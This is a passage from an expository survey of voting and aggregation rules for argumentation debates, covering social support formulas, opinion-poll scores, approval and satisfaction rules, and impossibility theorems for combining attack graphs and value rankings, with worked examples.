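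In this model, an argument that nobody has voted on has the same support, 0, as one that everybody rejects, so a new objection cannot weaken anything until somebody votes for it. Its first favourable vote raises its support to 0.91, even if 99 other people have read it and chosen not to vote.

### Cycles and multiple solutions

If the graph has no cycles, one can compute the strengths in order, starting with the arguments that have no attackers. In a cycle, the strengths depend on one another, so their equations must be solved together. A solution always exists, because the right-hand sides of the equations map every list of strengths between 0 and 1 continuously to another such list, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem such a map leaves at least one list unchanged.

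But an exhaustive domain requires a single result. Leite and Martins proved that the solution is unique if, for every argument, the number of attackers times the argument's support is less than 1. They conjectured that it is always unique. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, including Leite, proved the conjecture for up to three arguments and refuted it for four in *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (2017).

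The counterexample could arise on any platform. Suppose there are two arguments for a proposal and two against it, and each argument attacks both arguments on the other side. Each has one favourable vote and no unfavourable ones. With ε = 0.1, the equations have three solutions. In one, all four arguments have strength 0.37. In the other two, one side wins clearly even though the votes are balanced, with strengths of 0.89 for both its arguments and 0.01 for both opposing arguments.

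The equations alone therefore do not define a rule with an exhaustive domain. One could list the arguments in a fixed order and always choose the solution that gives the first argument the greatest strength, using the second to break ties, and so on. This rule would give a result for every profile, and it would be anonymous because the solutions depend only on the totals. But it would favour whichever side's argument came first on the list.

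Amgoud and colleagues suggest dividing every argument's support by the number of arguments, solving the equations and multiplying the resulting strengths by the same number. The uniqueness condition then always holds, and in the example all four arguments get 0.64. However, they also show that with this repair, adding unconnected arguments can reverse the order of two others. In one debate, two arguments had repaired strengths of 0.7074 and 0.7058. Adding 1,000 arguments unconnected to either changed the strengths to 0.9074 and 0.97.

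### Neutral votes in opinion polls

Rago and Toni avoid the problem by excluding cycles. In *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling* (2017), statements can support or attack one another, and every user gives every statement a plus, a minus or a question mark for a neutral vote. With N⁺ votes for a statement, N⁻ against it and U users, its base score is

0.5 + 0.5 · (N⁺ − N⁻)/U,

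or 0.5 if there are no users. A single favourable vote among 99 neutral ones gives 0.505, compared with 0.91 under Leite and Martins's formula. The ballot has no separate entry for a missing vote, so a platform would have to record a skipped statement as neutral.

The rule then adjusts the base score for the statement's supporters and attackers. Let s be 1 minus the product of (1 − strength) over all supporters, and let t be the same quantity for the attackers, with 0 for an empty group. If t is at least s, the statement's strength is its base score times 1 − (t − s). Otherwise, its strength is its base score plus s − t times the gap between the base score and 1.

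One of their examples is the statement that the UK should leave the European Union. The claim that staying is good for the economy attacks it, while complaints about immigration policies and membership fees support it. Suppose these three arguments have base scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and users are evenly split on leaving. Then t = 0.9 and s = 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the strength of the statement is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

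The rule satisfies exhaustive domain because its formulas have a value for every combination of votes and the calculation can always proceed from the bottom of the graph upwards. It satisfies anonymity because it uses only the numbers of users and votes. Since the rule is also not constant, no user's ballot can determine the result alone.

Rago and Toni nevertheless regard a ballot as irrational if the user agrees with a statement and one of its attackers but none of its supporters, or rejects a statement while agreeing with one of its supporters and none of its attackers. Of the 81 possible ballots on the four statements about leaving, 14 are irrational in this sense. In one of them, the user rejects leaving and agrees only with the complaint about immigration. The poll prompts this user to add a missing reason, for example that staying is good for world peace, instead of discarding the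 ballot.

This is a better response than exclusion, because the poll may be at fault. But adding a statement also influences the result. If all the users are neutral about world peace, the new statement has strength 0.5, t rises to 0.95, and the strength of leaving falls from 0.475 to 0.45. An objection that nobody has endorsed weakens its target, whereas under Leite and Martins's formula it would have no effect. Anonymity requires equal treatment of voters but does not restrict who may add statements.

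### Approval ballots

A simpler ballot lists only the arguments a voter approves of. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, accept any non-empty list, even one with conflicting arguments. Voters cannot express disapproval or neutrality, so leaving out an argument may mean they reject it, are unsure about it or never saw it.

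The result is a set of at most k points of view. Each is a preferred extension, a set of arguments that do not attack one another and together answer every attack from outside the set. Adding any further arguments would break at least one of these properties. Each voter is represented by the point of view that contains the largest share of the arguments they approved, and that share measures how well they are represented. The group can then maximise the sum of these shares, the lowest share or the number of voters whose share is 1.

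Bernreiter and colleagues illustrate the method with a Canadian discussion of electoral reform, to which they added the attacks by hand. They list ballots from 187 voters. One preferred extension combines all three arguments for proportional representation with both arguments for the single transferable vote, and it includes every argument approved by each of 135 voters. Adding a second point of view, with one argument for the existing system, two for proportional representation and one for a mixed system, raises this number to 159.

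These rules are anonymous because they use the voters' shares without regard to whose they are, provided that ties are broken the same way. They also give a result for every profile of permitted ballots, since every finite attack graph has a preferred extension. But the result can be hard to compute. Even with a single voter, deciding whether k points of view can fully represent everyone is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

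The definition needs ballots to be non-empty because the share for a blank ballot would be zero divided by zero, the same problem that arose for the recursive rule when everyone rejected a link. A platform could leave out blank ballots or count those voters as fully represented. Neither choice affects which outcome wins if the goal is to maximise the sum of the shares.

### Votes for, against and neither

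Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues, in *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation* (2024), let voters give each argument 1 (acceptance), −1 (rejection) or 0 (abstention). The one restriction is that nobody may give 1 to two arguments if one attacks the other, so the domain is exhaustive only for ballots that meet it. The restriction applies to each ballot separately and so does not interfere with anonymity, but it can exclude a fair number of people. In the Canadian discussion, 21 of the 187 voters approved conflicting arguments.

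The rules compare each ballot with each extension of the attack graph. Rossie and colleagues count the arguments on which the ballot and the extension agree, subtract those on which they disagree and ignore abstentions. An argument outside the extension counts as rejected. One rule chooses the extension with the highest total over all voters, and others give priority to the least satisfied voter.

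The rule that uses totals needs only each argument's net vote, which is the number of acceptances minus the number of rejections. The total for an extension is the sum of its members' net votes minus the sum of everyone else's. In an example with six voters, arguments a to e have net votes 4, −1, 1, −5 and 2, so the extension {a, e} gets (4 + 2) − (−1 + 1 − 5) = 11. No other extension gets more than 5. Finding the least satisfied voter, by contrast, requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

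Rossie and colleagues prove anonymity for every rule they compare, including versions of Bernreiter and colleagues' rules and Caminada and Pigozzi's operators. Their adaptation of the approval rules treats votes of 1 as approvals. A voter who only rejects arguments therefore has a blank approval ballot, which leaves the original formula for representation undefined.

The domain a rule can cover also depends on which extensions it can return. A stable extension must attack every argument outside it. Three arguments that attack one another in a circle have no stable extension, so a rule that can return only stable extensions has no result for that debate, whatever the votes. Every debate has a preferred extension, but in this one it is the empty set.

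In both models, the graph can also override the votes. An attack graph without cycles has exactly one preferred extension, so the rules return it however people vote. Suppose the only objection to a sports centre is that it is too expensive, and nothing in the graph attacks that objection. Even if everyone votes for the centre and against the objection, the rules accept the objection and reject the centre. No voter is a dictator, but whoever drew the graph has decided the outcome. Rossie and colleagues assume that somebody has removed invalid arguments and attacks beforehand, which is a large assumption for an open debate.

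They also examine a rule that deletes an attack from the graph if votes give the attacker less social support, by Leite and Martins's formula, than its target. Suppose a attacks b, and a and c attack each other. Two voters accept only a, three accept only b, and one accepts only c. Each voter rejects the other two arguments. The rule leaves only a's attack on c, so the group accepts a and b together, although a attacks b and no voter accepts both. The rule is anonymous, but votes about whether arguments are true are a poor guide to whether the arguments conflict.

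### Disagreement about the attacks

Agents can instead judge the attacks directly. In 2013 Eğilmez, Martins and Leite extended social argumentation to votes on attacks. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation* (2019), Chen and Endriss let each agent submit a complete attack graph over a common set of arguments. Four arguments allow twelve attacks between different arguments, and therefore 2¹² = 4,096 graphs. With three agents, an exhaustive domain has about 69 billion profiles, and Chen and Endriss define a rule as covering all of them.

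A quota rule accepts an attack if at least q of the n agents accept it. If q = 1, a single agent is enough, and if q = n, the agents must be unanimous. All quota rules are anonymous, so they have no dictator if there are at least two agents. But they can lose a conclusion on which everybody agrees. Suppose three agents consider these attacks:

| Attack | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
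| D (a grant would cover the cost) on B (too expensive) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B (too expensive) on C (build the centre) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C (build the centre) on D (a grant would cover the cost) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A (fees would cover the cost) on B (too expensive) | no | yes | no | no |

For example, agent 3 may think that building the centre would make the neighbourhood ineligible for the grant, but that its cost is no reason against it anyway. C is acceptable in each agent's graph because it either has no attacker or has an unattacked defender. But the agents accept C for different reasons, and voting on those reasons separately produces a majority graph with an unbroken cycle of three attacks, in which C is no longer acceptable.

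Chen and Endriss prove that changing the quota would not help in general. Their theorem has these premises:

- There are at least four arguments, and the rule covers every profile of attack graphs.
- The group accepts every attack that all agents accept.
- The group accepts no attack that all agents reject.
- Independence: whether the group accepts an attack depends only on which agents accept it.
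- Preservation: if an argument is acceptable in every agent's graph, it is acceptable in the group's graph.

Only dictatorships, in which the group copies one fixed agent's graph, satisfy all of these conditions. The theorem holds for six standard definitions of an extension, whether an acceptable argument must belong to at least one extension or to all of them.

The proof resembles the one for List and Pettit's judges, except that winning sets of agents now decide attacks instead of propositions.

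1. Chen and Endriss first show that the same sets are winning for every attack. The 2017 version of their paper had assumed this.
2. If S and T are winning, so are the agents they have in common. Let everyone accept the attack of D on B, let S accept that of B on C, T that of C on D, and only the common members that of A on B. C is then acceptable to every agent. The group accepts the first three attacks, which form a circle, so to preserve C it must also accept the fourth.
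3. Of any set and its complement, at least one is winning. Let everyone accept an attack of C on D, let the agents in S accept an attack of A on C, and let the others accept one of B on C. D has a defender in every agent's graph, so it needs one in the group's.
4. The empty set is not winning, because the group accepts no attack that everyone rejects. By step 2, a set and its complement therefore cannot both be winning. As with the judges, it follows that one agent belongs to every winning set and forms a winning set alone.

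Weaker requirements allow more rules. The rule with a quota of 1 preserves admissibility, meaning that if every agent regards a set of arguments as free of internal attacks and able to answer every attack from outside, so does the group. Another weak requirement is that the group's graph contain at least one unattacked argument whenever every agent's graph does. If there are at least as many arguments as agents, any independent rule that meets this requirement and treats all attacks alike must give at least one agent a veto over every attack. If the rule is also anonymous, every agent has a veto. With more agents than arguments, a high quota can meet the requirement without giving anyone a veto. For three arguments and 100 agents, a quota of 67 works. Accepting one attack on each of the three arguments would take at least 201 votes, but each agent leaves at least one argument unattacked and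 so can contribute at most two, for a total of 200.

*Collective Argumentation* (2021) applies Chen and Endriss's approach to disagreement about which arguments support one another.

### Rankings of values

Agents may disagree about attacks because they care about different things. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) assign each argument to a value, such as social fairness or economic viability. Each agent ranks the values and disregards an attack if the target's value ranks above the attacker's. The attacks that remain form the agent's defeat graph.

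A group can combine the rankings and derive a collective graph, or combine the graphs directly. In the paper's example, three experts consider a ban on diesel cars. They rank economic viability (EV), environmental responsibility (ER), social fairness (SF) and infrastructure efficiency (IE) as follows:

- Expert 1: EV, IE, SF, ER
- Expert 2: EV, ER, SF, IE
- Expert 3: SF, ER, EV, IE

The Borda rule gives a value one point for every value ranked below it. The totals are 7 for EV, 5 for SF, 4 for ER and 2 for IE. Since fairness (SF) ranks above the environment (ER), the objection that artisans cannot afford new cars still attacks the ban. An unattacked argument defends this objection in the collective graph, so the group rejects the ban. A majority vote on each attack produces the same graph.

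Voting on attacks can produce a graph that no ranking of the values explains, and Lisowski and colleagues show that no quota rule prevents this. They restrict the domain to profiles in which one assignment of values could explain all the agents' graphs. If the assignment is not fixed in advance, whether one agent's graph is permitted can depend on what the others submit. Even on this domain, if there are at least three values, a rule must be a dictatorship if it is independent, respects unanimity about attacks and always returns a graph that some ranking of the values explains. The proof encodes rankings as graphs and applies Arrow's theorem.

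Combining rankings always produces an explicable graph, but the result can depend on information that the agents' graphs do not contain. In the diesel debate, no argument about fairness attacks one about infrastructure, or the reverse, so Expert 2 would have the same graph with the ranking EV, ER, IE, SF. Fairness and the environment would then tie at 4 points. If the tie-break favoured the environment, the group would disregard the artisans' objection and accept the ban, although nobody's graph had changed. Lisowski and colleagues prove that, with at least three values, only a dictatorship avoids this dependence in general while respecting unanimity.

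They propose a compromise in which the agents submit graphs, a fixed procedure infers a ranking from each graph, and a rule such as Borda combines the rankings. They state that the method is anonymous if the rule for combining rankings is. This needs a further assumption, because their definition allows the procedure to infer different rankings from the same graph depending on the agent's place in the profile. Suppose the procedure infers EV, ER, SF, IE from expert 2's graph when that graph comes first and EV, ER, IE, SF when it comes second, and always infers the original rankings from the other two graphs. Exchanging the graphs of experts 1 and 2 would then change the decision on the ban, even though Borda is anonymous. The method is anonymous if the procedure infers the same ranking from a graph whoever submits it, and the order of the agents does not affect the assignment of values.
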